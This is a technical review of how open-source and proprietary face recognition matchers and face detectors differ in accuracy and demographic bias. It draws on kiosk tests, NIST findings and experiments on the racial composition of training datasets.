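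Some web photographs are also labelled with the wrong name. Dooley and colleagues checked two popular collections by hand and found people whose photographs were split between different spellings of their names, almost always people with non-Western names. The footballer Mesut Özil, for instance, appeared as "Mesut Zil". If a tester treats two spellings as two people, a matcher that correctly recognises the person is scored as making a false match. Such labelling errors can create a demographic disparity that the matcher did not cause.

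Each vendor has its own scale of scores, so choosing comparable thresholds would be a problem even with perfect photographs. Howard, Sirotin and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying the Extent to Which Race and Gender Features Determine Identity*, proposed a measure that needs no threshold. They averaged the similarity scores for each pair among 333 volunteers and calculated how much of the variation followed race and sex. The share ranged from 6% to 14% for five commercial algorithms and averaged 10%. It was below 2% for an iris recognition algorithm used as a control. The method would work equally well on open models and on systems that make no errors, but they applied it only to commercial products.

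### How far open models trail in accuracy

On clear photographs of adults, the best open models have caught up with commercial services, at least on an easy public benchmark. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested 19 open models and the services of Aliyun, iFLYTEK and Tencent in *OODFace*, using 6,000 pairs of web photographs from Labeled Faces in the Wild. The open models scored between 98.20% and 99.83%, and the services between 97.99% and 99.75%. The best open model, AdaFace, outscored the best service, Tencent's, by about five pairs.

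Kang and colleagues then damaged the photographs in 20 ways, including noise, fog, blur and heavy compression. The best open model still averaged 95.20% accuracy. The commercial services often failed to find a face, and when Kang and colleagues counted each of these failures as an error, average accuracy fell to 78.61% for Tencent, 69.72% for iFLYTEK and 64.27% for Aliyun.

The open models' large apparent win came under unequal conditions. Kang and colleagues located and aligned every face before damaging the images, so the open matchers never had to find a face in a damaged photograph. The commercial services had to run their own face detectors on the damaged images. On the images it accepted, Tencent's service averaged 96.71%, slightly better than the best open model, though those images were presumably easier. Refusing an unusable photograph can also be the right response, because the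 user can take another. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about which matcher is better, and Kang and colleagues did not break down the results by demographic group.

Results for open models depend partly on the model's age. *CounterFace* (2024) describes a test at an FMR of 1 in 1,000, using synthetic faces whose attributes the researchers altered one by one. Amazon's service, Face++ and two newer open models, AdaFace and MagFace, handled the changes better than the older FaceNet and ArcFace. Amazon's service and AdaFace did best, with no false non-matches in more than 100 combinations of attribute and demographic group. The ArcFace model was again a 34-layer network, while AdaFace and MagFace had 100 layers.

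The most recent comparison is a forensic test from November 2026. In *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison*, Geradts (2026) tested seven open models and one commercial system that forensic laboratories use, which he called System C. He generated images of 4,991 synthetic people as passport photographs, everyday scenes, poor CCTV stills and simulated video. At an overall FMR of 1 in 1,000, System C wrongly rejected 44.0% of genuine pairs on video, and the newest open model, AdaFace KP-RPE, wrongly rejected 44.5%.

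Geradts also converted each score into a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the score is if the two images show one person than if they show two. He then measured how misleading these ratios were on average, with lower values being better. The newest open model did better than System C on everyday scenes (0.090 against 0.115) and CCTV stills (0.115 against 0.127), but worse on video (0.362 against 0.347). Some of the other open models were clearly worse. The weakest, with values of 0.197, 0.204 and 0.500, was trained on a cleaned version of MS-Celeb-1M, the oldest training set in the group.

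All of these tests used fairly loose thresholds. Proprietary systems seem to keep a lead at strict ones, but the most specific figures come from InsightFace, which distributes open models but also sells closed ones, and so has a commercial interest in the comparison. According to its *Choosing a Face Recognition Model*, its closed models typically have a false non-match rate (FNMR) two to five times lower than its strongest open model at an FMR of one in a million. On hard photographs, such as masked, turned or low-resolution faces, it reports an FNMR of roughly 5–8% for the open model and 1–2% for the closed ones. InsightFace attributes the advantage to larger and more diverse training sets and to unpublished training methods.

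InsightFace measured this on internal tests that outsiders cannot repeat, and it recommends the closed models to the same readers. Prospective buyers who sign a preliminary agreement can check the claim on their own photographs in a free two-week trial. By the company's rule of thumb, they would need about 10 million impostor pairs to measure an FMR of one in a million. One advantage over the academic comparisons is that a single organisation had full access to both kinds of model and could run them in the same way.

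The claim is plausible. Howard, Sirotin and colleagues, citing NIST's results, also wrote in 2020 that leading commercial algorithms outperformed the available academic ones. But InsightFace considers its open models sufficient for most products that use cooperative photographs and an FMR of 1 in 100,000 or looser. That range includes the limit of 1 in 10,000 in the US identity guidelines.

For checking clear adult faces at that limit, choosing a new open model over an old one may therefore matter more than choosing between a good current open model and a good proprietary system. At an FMR of one in a million, or on poor photographs, a reasonable working estimate is that open models produce two to five times as many false non-matches as proprietary systems, though this estimate rests mainly on a seller's claims.

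### Children and infants

In *Face Recognition Algorithm Bias* (2019), Srinivas, Ricanek and colleagues tested five commercial systems, two government systems and one open system on web photographs of 745 child actors and other young celebrities. All eight systems did worse on the children than on 1,680 people from Labeled Faces in the Wild, most of them adults.

At an FMR of 1 in 1,000, the systems wrongly rejected between 24% and 57% of the children's genuine pairs. Srinivas and colleagues named the developers of three commercial systems and of the open one, which came from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, but did not have permission to name the other four. They labelled all eight results with letters, so readers cannot tell which belongs to the open system. The study therefore shows that proprietary systems had a serious problem with children, but not whether the open system's problem was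 worse. Combining the scores of all eight systems helped little, as the best combination still rejected about 22% of genuine pairs. This suggests that the systems probably failed on many of the same photographs.

Part of the disparity may arise because children's faces change as they grow. Srinivas and colleagues compared each child's earliest photograph with the rest, many of which showed the child years later. They had no ages for the comparison group, so they could not match the age gaps between photographs. The result therefore does not isolate the effect of being young, though a child whose passport is several years old does face the same problem.

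*Child Face Recognition at Scale* (2023) makes a slightly closer comparison, using synthetic faces. Two open models, ArcFace and MagFace, and one commercial system all gave pairs of different children higher similarity scores the younger the children were, which makes false matches more likely. The open models' scores rose sharply from the group aged four to seven to the group aged one to four, but the commercial system's did not. This suggests that the commercial developer had done more to make its system work on toddlers, although synthetic toddlers may resemble one another more than real ones do.

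Researchers in 2026 tested four open models (FaceNet, ArcFace, MagFace and CosFace) on real children under three they had photographed in seven sessions over 24 months. At a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, the false non-match rate was 69.3% for infants up to six months old and 35.3% for children aged two and a half to three. Recognition was better when less time had passed between photographs. Further training to make the embeddings more stable over time raised the share of accepted genuine pairs by more than 12%. The results show that open models are unsuitable for infants, but not that proprietary systems would do better, because the researchers didn't test any.

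### Whether open models treat groups less equally

In Geradts's comparison of disparities, the clearest recent one, the proprietary system did worse. He ran System C and the seven open models on 65,351 photographs of real adults from FairFace, a public collection with labels for seven racial groups. He set each system's threshold so that its average FMR across groups was 1 in 1,000, which meant no system could look fairer by accepting more impostors overall.

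| False matches on FairFace | System C | Seven open models |
|---|---|---|
| Highest group ÷ lowest group | 8.7 | 2.8–3.6 |
| Women ÷ men | 2.5 | 1.5–1.8 |

System C had its highest FMR on Indian faces, roughly 1 in 500, and its lowest on White faces, roughly 1 in 4,200. Both rates are inferred from the group figures.

System C's ratio of 8.7 is unstable, however. FairFace does not identify the people in its photographs, so two pictures of the same person can end up in an impostor pair and count as a false match. Geradts removed pairs that looked like near-duplicates, but raising the similarity cut-off from 0.75 to 0.80 increased the ratio from 8.7 to 15.7. The very low false match rate for White faces also makes the ratio unstable. Without identities, Geradts could not measure false non-matches on FairFace.

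The choice of photographs affects the measured bias at least as much as the choice of matcher. Geradts also ran six of the open models on Racial Faces in the Wild, leaving out the one trained on MS-Celeb-1M. The highest group's FMR was 6 to 19 times the lowest group's on that dataset, compared with about three times on FairFace. On the photographs that both kinds of system processed, the open models were fairer, but comparing their result on Racial Faces in the Wild with System C's result on FairFace could suggest that they were less fair.

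Open and proprietary matchers also tend to disadvantage the same people. In Geradts's synthetic CCTV and video images, false matches were two to three times as common as average for Afro-Caribbean, South Asian and Southeast Asian people, but almost never occurred for Europeans. Of the 18 ancestry groups, 15 were each consistently above or consistently below the average across all seven systems with complete results. The image generator exaggerated the differences by making people in some groups look too much alike. Using a second generator roughly halved one of his measures of bias. Tests on real photographs confirmed the general direction of the differences.

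On the synthetic passport photographs, results hardly differed between groups for any system. This is weak evidence that real passport checks work equally well for all groups, because NIST has found large differences in false matches between groups on high-quality portraits of real people.

Among the open models, higher accuracy did not bring smaller disparities either. Geradts measured how far the likelihood ratios from a single shared calibration favoured one ancestry group over another. On synthetic video, the newest and most accurate open model had the largest distortion, about a factor of 6.5 between the most and least favoured groups, compared with 4.5 for the proprietary System C. On FairFace, however, System C had larger disparities than the open models.

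InsightFace states that the gap between the best and worst demographic groups is smaller in its closed models at strict thresholds, but gives no figures for the difference. The Lucy Family Institute's *Is AI better at recognizing faces than you are?* (2026) describes a University of Notre Dame study that compared commercial and open-source systems with the judgements of 4,000 people. The systems often disagreed with one another and were less accurate on races that were rare in their training data, but the summary does not give separate results for open and commercial systems.

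The direct tests do not support a general claim that open models have larger relative disparities than proprietary systems. The 2019 results were almost level, the best services in 2021 made too few errors to judge their disparities, and one commercial system in 2026 had a disparity more than twice that of any of the seven open models tested on the same real faces. That commercial system is a single anonymous product and cannot represent the whole market, especially since NIST's results vary widely between vendors.

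Lower accuracy can still harm some groups more than others, even if the ratios between groups' error rates are the same in both models. Suppose a bank wants an FMR of one in a million but will not reject more than 2% of genuine customers. If InsightFace's figures for hard photographs are right, the closed model meets both conditions, while the open one rejects 5% to 8% of genuine customers at that FMR. To reject fewer, the bank would have to lower the open model's threshold. Every group would then have more false matches, and the group that already had the most would usually have the largest absolute increase.

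## Old open-source face detectors and darker skin

A matcher can only compare faces that a face detector has found. Most comparisons of open and commercial matchers barely test detection, because they use photographs in which the face is easy to find or exclude faces the software missed. But Cook, Cuffney and colleagues (2025) report in *Performance Differentials in Deployed Biometric Systems Caused by Open-Source Face Detectors* that in busy places such as airports, failure to obtain a usable face image is often the main source of error. They traced the failures of one travel kiosk to an open-source detector that uses a method from 2001.

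A vendor can use a free detector like this to find faces before passing them to a proprietary matcher. Cook and colleagues noted that customers generally do not ask how well the detector performs.

### How three free detectors work

OpenCV, a free image-processing library, offers a face detector called a Haar cascade. It slides a small window across the image at many sizes and tests whether each window contains a face. The tests compare the brightness of neighbouring rectangles by subtracting the pixel total of one from that of another and checking the difference against a threshold. In an OpenCV tutorial, Huamán gave two examples of useful comparisons: the eye region is often darker than the nose and cheeks, and the eyes are darker than the bridge of the nose.

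A window of 24 by 24 pixels allows more than 160,000 such comparisons. The method's inventors, Paul Viola and Michael Jones, used training pictures to select about 6,000 of them and set the thresholds. They arranged the comparisons in 38 stages, with one comparison in the first stage and ten in the next. The detector discards a window as soon as it fails a stage, so an average window needs only about ten comparisons. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) explains that this made the method fast enough for the digital cameras of the 2000s, whereas running even a small neural network on every window had been slow in the 1990s. The drawback is that later stages can't recover a face that fails an early one.

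Dlib, another free library, has a detector that uses gradient histograms, a technique from 2005. The software measures how steeply and in which direction the brightness changes at each pixel. It divides the detection window into small cells and adds up the changes in each direction within each cell, which gives a rough sketch of edges such as the jawline. A linear classifier then multiplies each total by a learned weight, sums the results and reports a face if the sum passes a threshold. Dlib's developers trained the detector on 3,000 images from Labeled Faces in the Wild, according to Fernández Villán's *Mastering OpenCV 4 with Python* (2019).

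A neural detector learns its own visual features from examples. The one that Cook and colleagues tested, which also runs in OpenCV, is a single-shot detector, meaning that it passes the whole image through layers of learned filters once. For each of many candidate boxes of different sizes and shapes, it scores how likely the box is to contain a face and predicts a correction to the box's position and size. The model's files have been free to download since at least 2018.

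### Why contrast rules fail on dark skin

Dark skin reflects less light, so the difference in brightness between the cheeks and the eyes is smaller. For example, on a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white), a light-skinned face might have pixel values of 180 for the cheeks and 90 for the eye region, a difference of 90. A dark-skinned face might have values of 60 and 30, a difference of only 30.

The Haar cascade partly corrects for this by dividing each difference by the standard deviation of brightness in the window. If the eye region fills a sixth of the window and skin fills the rest, the corrected difference is about 2.7 standard deviations for both faces.

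The correction fails when the window includes something bright. Suppose pale background with a value of 220 takes up 10% of the window, the eye region 15% and skin 75%. The corrected difference is still 2.5 for the light-skinned face, but it drops to 0.6 for the dark-skinned one, because the background causes most of the brightness variation in that window. A threshold of 1 would accept the light-skinned face and reject the dark-skinned one. Glare on glasses can have the same effect. In dim light, camera noise can hide the small differences that remain.

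Gradient histograms usually correct for contrast within small neighbourhoods, so a bright patch at the edge of the window affects only the cells near it. Dlib's detector uses these histograms, so it should be less sensitive to skin tone, though noise can still hide faint edges.

Researchers already knew that the Haar cascade had trouble with poor photographs. *Can We Boost the Power of the Viola-Jones Face Detector Using Pre-processing?* (2017) describes attempts to adjust dark or blurry images before running the detector. Retraining was an alternative, but a cascade trained on blurry faces would suit only blurry images.

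### Two kiosks and 624 volunteers

Cook and colleagues tested two kiosks that were close to wide deployment for processing travellers. Each kiosk had to take one usable picture of a person standing at a marker on the floor. Kiosk A used an undisclosed proprietary detector, while kiosk B used two of OpenCV's Haar cascades, one for frontal faces and one for eyes. All 624 volunteers used kiosk A and then kiosk B.

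Kiosk A failed to acquire two people (0.32%), and kiosk B failed to acquire 44 (7.05%). Both kiosks failed on one person, only kiosk B failed on 43, and only kiosk A failed on one. If the kiosks had been equally good, the probability of such a lopsided split would have been below one in a billion.

Kiosk B failed on 9.4% of Black volunteers and 4.0% of white volunteers. Among the volunteers with the darkest skin, the rate was 17.7%. It also failed on 15.4% of people wearing glasses, compared with 3.3% of those without, and on 24.1% of people with head coverings, compared with 4.6% of those without.

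These characteristics overlap. Older people are more likely to wear glasses, for instance, so a raw difference between age groups may really be an effect of glasses. To separate the effects, Cook and colleagues fitted a logistic regression:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here p is the probability of failure, each x is a characteristic of the person, and each b is the estimated strength of its effect. The researchers started with race, age, sex, height, skin lightness, glasses and head coverings. They kept skin lightness, glasses, head coverings and age, the only variables that improved the fit enough to justify a more complicated model.

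The coefficient for skin lightness was −0.63 per standard deviation, so each standard deviation of darker skin multiplied the odds of failure by about 1.9 (e^0.63). Glasses and head coverings each multiplied the odds by nearly 7, though an operator can ask travellers to take off their glasses. For a person of average age without glasses or a head covering, the modelled failure rate rose from 0.45% at the lightest skin in the sample to 8.03% at the darkest.

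### Skin lightness predicted failures better than race

Volunteers reported their own race, but Cook and colleagues measured skin lightness with a calibrated colour meter on both temples. Once the model included this measurement, race no longer improved it enough to be included. The model would therefore predict different failure rates for a dark-skinned and a light-skinned volunteer who both identified as Black. Cook and colleagues thought this was probably because of how skin lightness interacts with camera optics.

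Race may still have had a separate effect. The selection rule, the Bayesian information criterion, adds a penalty of about 6.4 for each extra coefficient. Skin lightness needs one coefficient, while race needs two because the researchers sorted people into three groups (Black, White and Other). The penalty for including race was therefore twice as large, and with only 44 failures the rule could have missed a modest effect.

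The finding still matters for testing, because NIST's grouping by region of birth would obscure an effect like this one. It is also a reason to examine the camera as well as the software. In 2022, Yevgeniy Sirotin, one of the kiosk researchers, presented evidence that camera calibration misrepresents human skin tones and appears to contribute to demographic disparities, according to Biometric Update's *Research indicates improved skin tone calibration can raise face biometrics accuracy* (2022).

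### The same photographs, three free detectors

The kiosks differed in more than their detectors, so Cook and colleagues ran all three free detectors on the 622 images kiosk A had taken. They couldn't use kiosk B's images because those didn't include the people it had failed to acquire. A detection counted only if the box included both eyes, the nose and the mouth.

OpenCV's Haar cascade missed 8.36% of the faces, Dlib's detector missed 4.02%, and the neural detector missed none. The researchers then fitted the same kind of regression to the failures of the two older detectors. Each pair of figures in the table shows the modelled failure rates at the two ends of one characteristic. The other characteristics are held at their average, except glasses and head coverings, which are treated as absent.

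| Characteristic | Kiosk B | OpenCV on kiosk A's images | Dlib on kiosk A's images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightest to darkest skin | 0.45% to 8.03% | 0.28% to 24.34% | 0.32% to 5.91% |
| Without and with a head covering | 1.43% and 8.89% | 1.79% and 7.27% | 1.03% and 7.94% |
| Without and with glasses | 1.43% and 9.04% | 1.79% and 11.88% | No effect retained |
| Youngest to oldest | 0.53% to 4.40% | No effect retained | No effect retained |
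| Shortest to tallest | No effect retained | No effect retained | 0.02% to 22.80% |

The Haar cascade's overall failure rate was close to kiosk B's, and skin lightness, glasses and head coverings mattered for both. This is good evidence that the detector caused most of kiosk B's failures. Age mattered only for kiosk B, so its effect may have come from another part of the system.

The 24.34% figure comes from the rerun on kiosk A's images, not from kiosk B itself. It is also an estimate for people with the darkest skin in the sample, and there were few of them. Its standard error of about 8 percentage points gives a 95% interval of very roughly 12% to 43%, and the disparity is large even at the bottom of that range.

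The neural detector had no failures in 622 images, which supports a true failure rate below about 0.5% by the rule of three. For a subgroup of 60 people, the limit would be 5%, so the detector could still have a small disparity that this test missed.

All three detectors were free, and switching to the neural one removed every failure, so the detector's age and design mattered more than whether it was open. Kiosk A's success does not show that closed software is better in general, because its detector might use the same kind of neural network.

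John Howard, one of the researchers, is quoted in Biometric Update's *Facial recognition systems based on older methods show high levels of bias* as warning: "Please don't use OpenCV in publicly facing applications that deal with faces." His warning is broader than the evidence supports, since the neural detector also ran in OpenCV. Biometric Update suggested that developers had trained the older detectors mainly on lighter-skinned people, but Cook and colleagues did not examine the training photographs.

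The paper recommended that software libraries retire the older detectors where better ones are as easy to use. OpenCV (2025) similarly planned to move the Haar cascade and its own gradient-histogram detector to a separate set of extra modules in version 5, and it advised users to choose deep learning instead. Version 5 came out in June 2026 (Gola and Singh, *OpenCV 5 Is Here*, 2026). Developers can still install the extra modules, and the change does not replace detectors in products already in use, some of which keep outdated components for years.

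### Why enrolment photographs hid the problem

Before the kiosk test, staff had photographed the same volunteers in a style suitable for an identity document, facing the camera in front of a grey background, with neutral expressions and no glasses or head coverings. The Haar cascade missed 0.32% of faces in these photographs, and the other two detectors missed none. A developer who tested only on such photographs would have had no reason to replace the Haar cascade, though its failure rate was 26 times as high on the kiosk images.

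An unrepresentative group of testers can also hide the problem. If 95% of the people testing kiosk B had the lightest skin in the sample and 5% had the darkest, the modelled failure rates of 0.45% and 8.03% would give an overall failure rate of only about 0.8%.

Even photographs from real use can be misleading if the kiosk saved only its successful captures. Cook and colleagues therefore recommended testing complete systems with varied volunteers before deployment.

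The US Department of Homeland Security found a similar pattern in a prototype for TSA PreCheck, an airport screening programme. According to MeriTalk, the prototype captured between 88% and 97% of faces and was less successful with darker skin. The department added a manual capture option in response. An unattended check on a phone or laptop may not have one, which is a concern for exam-monitoring software that uses free detectors.

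### Commercial and academic detectors under noise

Cook and colleagues mainly compared old methods with a newer one. Comparing open and commercial detectors from the same period is a better way to judge whether openness matters. *Robustness Disparities in Face Detection* (Dooley, Wei and colleagues, 2022) does this, comparing services from Amazon, Microsoft and Google with three publicly downloadable academic neural detectors: MogFace, TinaFace and YOLO5Face.

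The researchers took 66,662 photographs from four public collections and altered each one in 75 ways, using 15 kinds of noise, blur, weather effects and digital distortion at five strengths. They then measured how closely each detector's result on each altered image matched its result on the original.

The commercial services were more robust on average in all four collections, though MogFace was clearly more robust than all three in one. All six detectors were less robust for darker-skinned people than for lighter-skinned people, and for older people than for middle-aged people. Robustness was lower for men than for women in 19 of the 24 combinations of detector and collection.

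Neither commercial nor academic detectors had consistently larger disparities. A commercial service had the largest disparity by skin type, while an academic model had the largest disparity by age in most image collections. Only one collection had skin-type labels, so the skin-type finding is based on that collection alone.

An earlier version of the work, *Are Commercial Face Detection Models as Biased as Academic Models?* (2022), drew the harsher conclusion that commercial detectors were always at least as biased as an academic one. That standard is demanding because a commercial service had to be less biased than all three academic models to avoid the criticism. The later conclusion of no systematic difference is a better summary.

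The test treated each detector's own result on the original photograph as the correct answer, so if a detector missed a face in the original, missing it again in the altered image did not count as an error. The test therefore measured stability under noise and could have overlooked people whom a detector never finds. The software it tested also dates from 2021 or earlier.

### Newer neural detectors still differ between groups

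In *WIDER-FAIR*, Moussi, Ronval and colleagues (2026) trained the neural detector YOLOv5 on everyday photographs that one of them had labelled by perceived ethnicity and sex. The detector found Black faces less often than others, even though the test photographs were equally difficult for each group. When the researchers left Indian faces out of training, it found 86.5% of Black faces and between 89.4% and 92.0% of faces in every other group. When they left out Black faces instead, it found 83.5% of Black faces.

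Leaving out Black faces thus widened the gap, but it was already about four percentage points with them included. Each group's share of the training data doesn't fully explain the results either. About 71% of the labelled images showed white people, yet the detector found Asian and Indian faces slightly more often than white ones.

Other neural detectors have different patterns. In *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025) tested two free ones, RetinaFace and MTCNN, on photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas, grouped by pronouns, skin type and ancestry. RetinaFace did worst on a group of light-skinned men with African ancestry, and MTCNN did worst on a group of men with European ancestry and medium-dark skin. Both detectors found women more reliably than men, in RetinaFace's case partly because bald heads made faces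 harder to detect.

A neural detector can also be much worse than an old one on unsuitable images. *FairDeFace* (2025) describes a test of five free detectors on several collections of faces. MTCNN did best, finding nearly all the faces in every collection, and Dlib's and OpenCV's older detectors came next. On Balanced Faces in the Wild, however, RetinaFace found only 28% of the faces, and a single-shot detector found almost none, although a detector of that type missed nobody in the kiosk images. Geradts noted that the images in this collection are small crops, which may be the reason.

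Settings can matter as much as the choice of detector. In Geradts's own set of synthetic images, many of them degraded to look like CCTV or video, the open neural detector SCRFD found no face in 14.9%. Adding the open detector YuNet as a backup reduced this to 3.4%. The commercial System C missed 22% at its default setting. Geradts reduced this to 3.3%, about the same as the two open detectors together, by lowering the minimum distance between the eyes that System C would accept.

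## The photographs open models are trained on

How well a matcher tells one person's face from another's depends heavily on the photographs used to train its network. Many open models were trained on pictures of celebrities that researchers collected from the web. Outsiders can check whose faces those collections contain, but they can't do so for the private collections behind proprietary systems. The open collections represent demographic groups very unevenly, though experiments with more even collections suggest that this explains only part of the disparity in error rates.

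### Celebrity photographs from the web

| Training set | People | Photographs | Source | Caucasian / African / Asian / Indian (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASIA-WebFace | 10,575 | 494,414 | IMDb | 84.5 / 11.3 / 2.6 / 1.6 |
| VGGFace2 | 9,131 | 3.3 million | Google Image Search | 74.2 / 15.8 / 6.0 / 4.0 |
| MS-Celeb-1M | 100,000 | 8–10 million | Web | 76.3 / 14.5 / 6.6 / 2.6 |
| Glint360K | 360,000 | 17 million | Web | Uneven |
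| WebFace260M, cleaned version | 2 million | 42 million | Web | Uneven |

Most of the dataset sizes come from *CASIA-Face-Africa* (Muhammad, Wang and colleagues, 2021) and *Eight Years of Face Recognition Research* (2022). WebFace260M is named after its uncleaned version, which has 260 million face images of 4 million people. Developers often train on smaller parts of it, called WebFace4M and WebFace12M.

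The collectors did not record anyone's race, so Wang and colleagues estimated the percentages. *DenseFace* describes the ethnic mix of the two largest sets only as non-uniform.

About 8,000 of the half a million photographs in CASIA-WebFace are of Indian people. A larger collection does not necessarily solve the problem. For *Mitigate Bias in Face Recognition using Skewness-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, Wang and Deng (2019) searched the 100,000 celebrities in MS-Celeb-1M for people to put in a balanced training set and could get only about 2,000 Indians and 5,000 Asians. They calculated that East Asia and India together supply 8% of the faces in common training sets but have 44% of the world's population.

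The usual benchmarks are skewed in the same direction. White people make up between 62.7% and 88.0% of the pairs in five standard test sets, according to *SynthFaces* (2026). A model could therefore do badly on Indian faces and still get an excellent overall score, and a developer who relies on these benchmarks may not notice.

Two of the collections, MS-Celeb-1M and VGGFace2, have been withdrawn or restricted and are no longer freely available from their original publishers, as Chettaoui, Ozgur and colleagues (2026) noted in *IJCB-AFMFR 2026*. But researchers had already made cleaned copies of MS-Celeb-1M, and these remain in use. One of them, MS1MV3, has about 5 million photographs of 91,000 people, according to *The Impact of Racial Distribution in Training Data on Face Recognition Bias* (2022). In 2026, *DenseFace* still used models trained on another copy, MS1MV2. In the same paper that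 noted the withdrawal, Chettaoui and colleagues tested for bias with Racial Faces in the Wild, which is drawn from MS-Celeb-1M.

### What vendors may have instead

Vendors' training data are mostly unknown. Grother and colleagues wrote only that networks learn from identity-labelled images "available to the developer". NIST tests finished algorithms and does not ask what data they were trained on. InsightFace attributes its closed models' lead partly to larger and more diverse training sets, but outsiders cannot inspect those sets.

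A company that runs identity checks could train its matcher on the images it collects. Each successful check gives it a selfie and the portrait from the same person's identity card, which is the kind of pair the matcher has to compare. The customers are ordinary people using ordinary phones, whereas celebrities usually have better lighting and photographers and do not represent how most people look or dress. When Muhammad and colleagues photographed volunteers in Nigeria, most of the women wore some form of head covering, and the researchers noted that such pictures are relatively scarce on the internet.

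It is unclear how many vendors train on their customers' images. Contracts or privacy law may forbid it, and a vendor that trains on them has little reason to publish the details. The demographic mix of these images is also unknown and may be uneven. A company that mainly serves European banks would collect mainly European faces. Some labels would also be wrong, because when an impostor passed the check, the two images compared would enter the training set as a genuine pair.

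Customer data also has a weakness, because one identity check yields only two images per person, while the cleaned WebFace260M averages 21 and VGGFace2 averages more than 360. This could matter because Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets*, found that adding photographs of people already in a training set sometimes improved accuracy for all racial groups more than adding new people did. A vendor with many repeat customers would have less of a problem.

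Researchers without customers can photograph volunteers, but this is slow. Muhammad and colleagues took three months to photograph 1,183 people at several sites in Nigeria. They collected 38,546 images, less than a tenth as many as CASIA-WebFace has, and the consent forms allow only academic use.

### Why rare faces look alike to a network

A network has to learn to find small differences between similar-looking people to give them different embeddings. It gets much less training at this for groups with few members in the dataset.

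A set of 10,000 people with the racial mix of CASIA-WebFace would have 8,450 Caucasian people and 160 Indian people. The Caucasian people would form about 35.7 million pairs and the Indian people only 12,720, so there would be 53 times as many Caucasian people but about 2,800 times as many Caucasian pairs. The network can often separate an Indian person from the rest of the set using coarse features that most Indian people share. Those features are useless for comparing two Indian strangers later, so their impostor scores will be higher.

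To measure this effect, Wang and Deng trained a 34-layer network on CASIA-WebFace and used it to compute embeddings of the photographs in Racial Faces in the Wild. For each person, they measured how far the embeddings spread around their average, and how far that average was from the average of the most similar other person in the same group.

| | Caucasian | Indian | Asian | African |
|---|---|---|---|---|
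| Share of training set | 84.5% | 1.6% | 2.6% | 11.3% |
| Spread of one person's photographs | 36.2° | 34.9° | 36.2° | 36.2° |
| Angle to the most similar other person | 65.8° | 59.7° | 56.5° | 58.5° |
| Cosine similarity at that angle | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.52 |

The network placed photographs of the same person about equally close together in every group, but it placed different people closer together in some groups than in others. For a Caucasian person, the most similar other person had a cosine similarity of about 0.41, compared with 0.55 for an Asian person. Using one threshold for everyone therefore produces more false matches among Asian people. How well the network separated people within a group did not exactly follow the group's share of the training data. Indian people were the rarest in training, but the network separated them better than it separated Asian or African people.

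The effect is older than modern neural networks. *Accuracy comparison across face recognition algorithms* (Cavazos, Phillips and colleagues, 2019) describes an early experiment in which researchers trained a model on mostly Caucasian faces with an Asian minority, and then did the reverse. The model was more accurate on whichever group was in the majority. Later work found no such bias in a type of algorithm whose features programmers had fixed in advance, which also suggests that the bias comes from learning. People also recognise faces of their own race more accurately than those of other races, which psychologists attribute to experience.

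The best evidence on proprietary systems is indirect. In NIST's 2019 tests, some algorithms developed in China had low false match rates (FMRs) on East Asian faces, sometimes lower than on white faces. Most other algorithms had high rates on the same photographs, so the difference must come from how developers built the algorithms, not from poor image quality or a natural resemblance between East Asian people.

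Training data are the most likely explanation, but NIST did not investigate causes and used the developer's location only as a proxy for training data. Chinese companies may also have tested and tuned their products more carefully on East Asian faces. Cavazos and colleagues described a similar result from 2011, when a combination of eight Western algorithms did better on Caucasian faces and a combination of five East Asian algorithms did better on East Asian faces. The researchers in that study also did not know what data the algorithms were trained on.

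### Equal numbers do not give equal errors

If under-representation causes the disparity, training on equal numbers of people from each group should remove it. Two related teams in Beijing tried this with the same type of 34-layer network and tested the trained networks on the difficult pairs in Racial Faces in the Wild. The table shows the percentage of pairs each network got wrong.

| Training set | People | Caucasian | Indian | Asian | African | Worst ÷ best |
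|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASIA-WebFace | 10,575 | 7.85 | 12.00 | 16.02 | 15.07 | 2.0 |
| Equalizedface (balanced) | 14,000 | 6.08 | 7.02 | 9.40 | 9.02 | 1.5 |
| BUPT-Globalface (world population) | 38,000 | 2.63 | 4.32 | 5.45 | 6.13 | 2.3 |
| BUPT-Balancedface (balanced) | 28,000 | 3.82 | 5.33 | 6.28 | 6.02 | 1.6 |

Wang and colleagues built the first balanced set, Equalizedface, with 3,500 people from each group. Training on it instead of CASIA-WebFace cut errors by about 40% for Indian, Asian and African faces. Errors also fell for Caucasian faces, although Equalizedface probably had less than half as many Caucasian people as CASIA-WebFace. Balance cannot explain that improvement, so Equalizedface must have had other advantages too, perhaps more people overall or photographs more like those in the test.

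The second comparison gives weaker support for balancing the training data. Wang and Deng built one set with roughly the world's ethnic proportions and another with 7,000 people from each group. The balanced set reduced the ratio between the worst and best groups' error rates from 2.3 to 1.6, but mostly by making the network worse on Caucasian faces. The network also made more errors on Indian and Asian faces, and only slightly fewer on African faces (6.02% instead of 6.13%). The balanced set was smaller, which probably accounts for much of the lost accuracy. Kotwal and Marcel warned in their review that balancing a collection by removing people from the largest group discards a lot of useful training data.

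In a third experiment, Wang and Deng kept the training set at 12,000 people and raised the Caucasian share from 40% to 70%, which halved each of the other groups from 2,400 people to 1,200. The error rate rose from 15.8% to 17.0% for African faces and fell from 10.3% to 9.3% for Caucasian faces. Both shifts are in the expected direction but small for such a large change in the data. Even with Caucasians at 40%, the African error rate was about one and a half times the Caucasian one.

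Training on faces from one group also helps a network verify faces from other groups. Wang and colleagues trained separate networks, each on 7,000 people from a single group. The network trained only on Indian people got 9.63% of Indian pairs wrong, while the balanced network, trained on half as many Indian people, got 7.02% wrong. Only the Asian network made fewer errors on its own group than the balanced network did, at 8.73% compared with 9.40%.

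*Mitigating Face Recognition Bias via Group Adaptive Classifier* (2020) reports that a network trained without any white faces was still more accurate on them than on Black or East Asian faces. The paper concludes that white faces help a network learn facial features in general, but this does not explain why a network that never saw white faces would do so well on them. A simpler possibility is that the white pairs in the test are easier to verify, for instance because the photographs are better.

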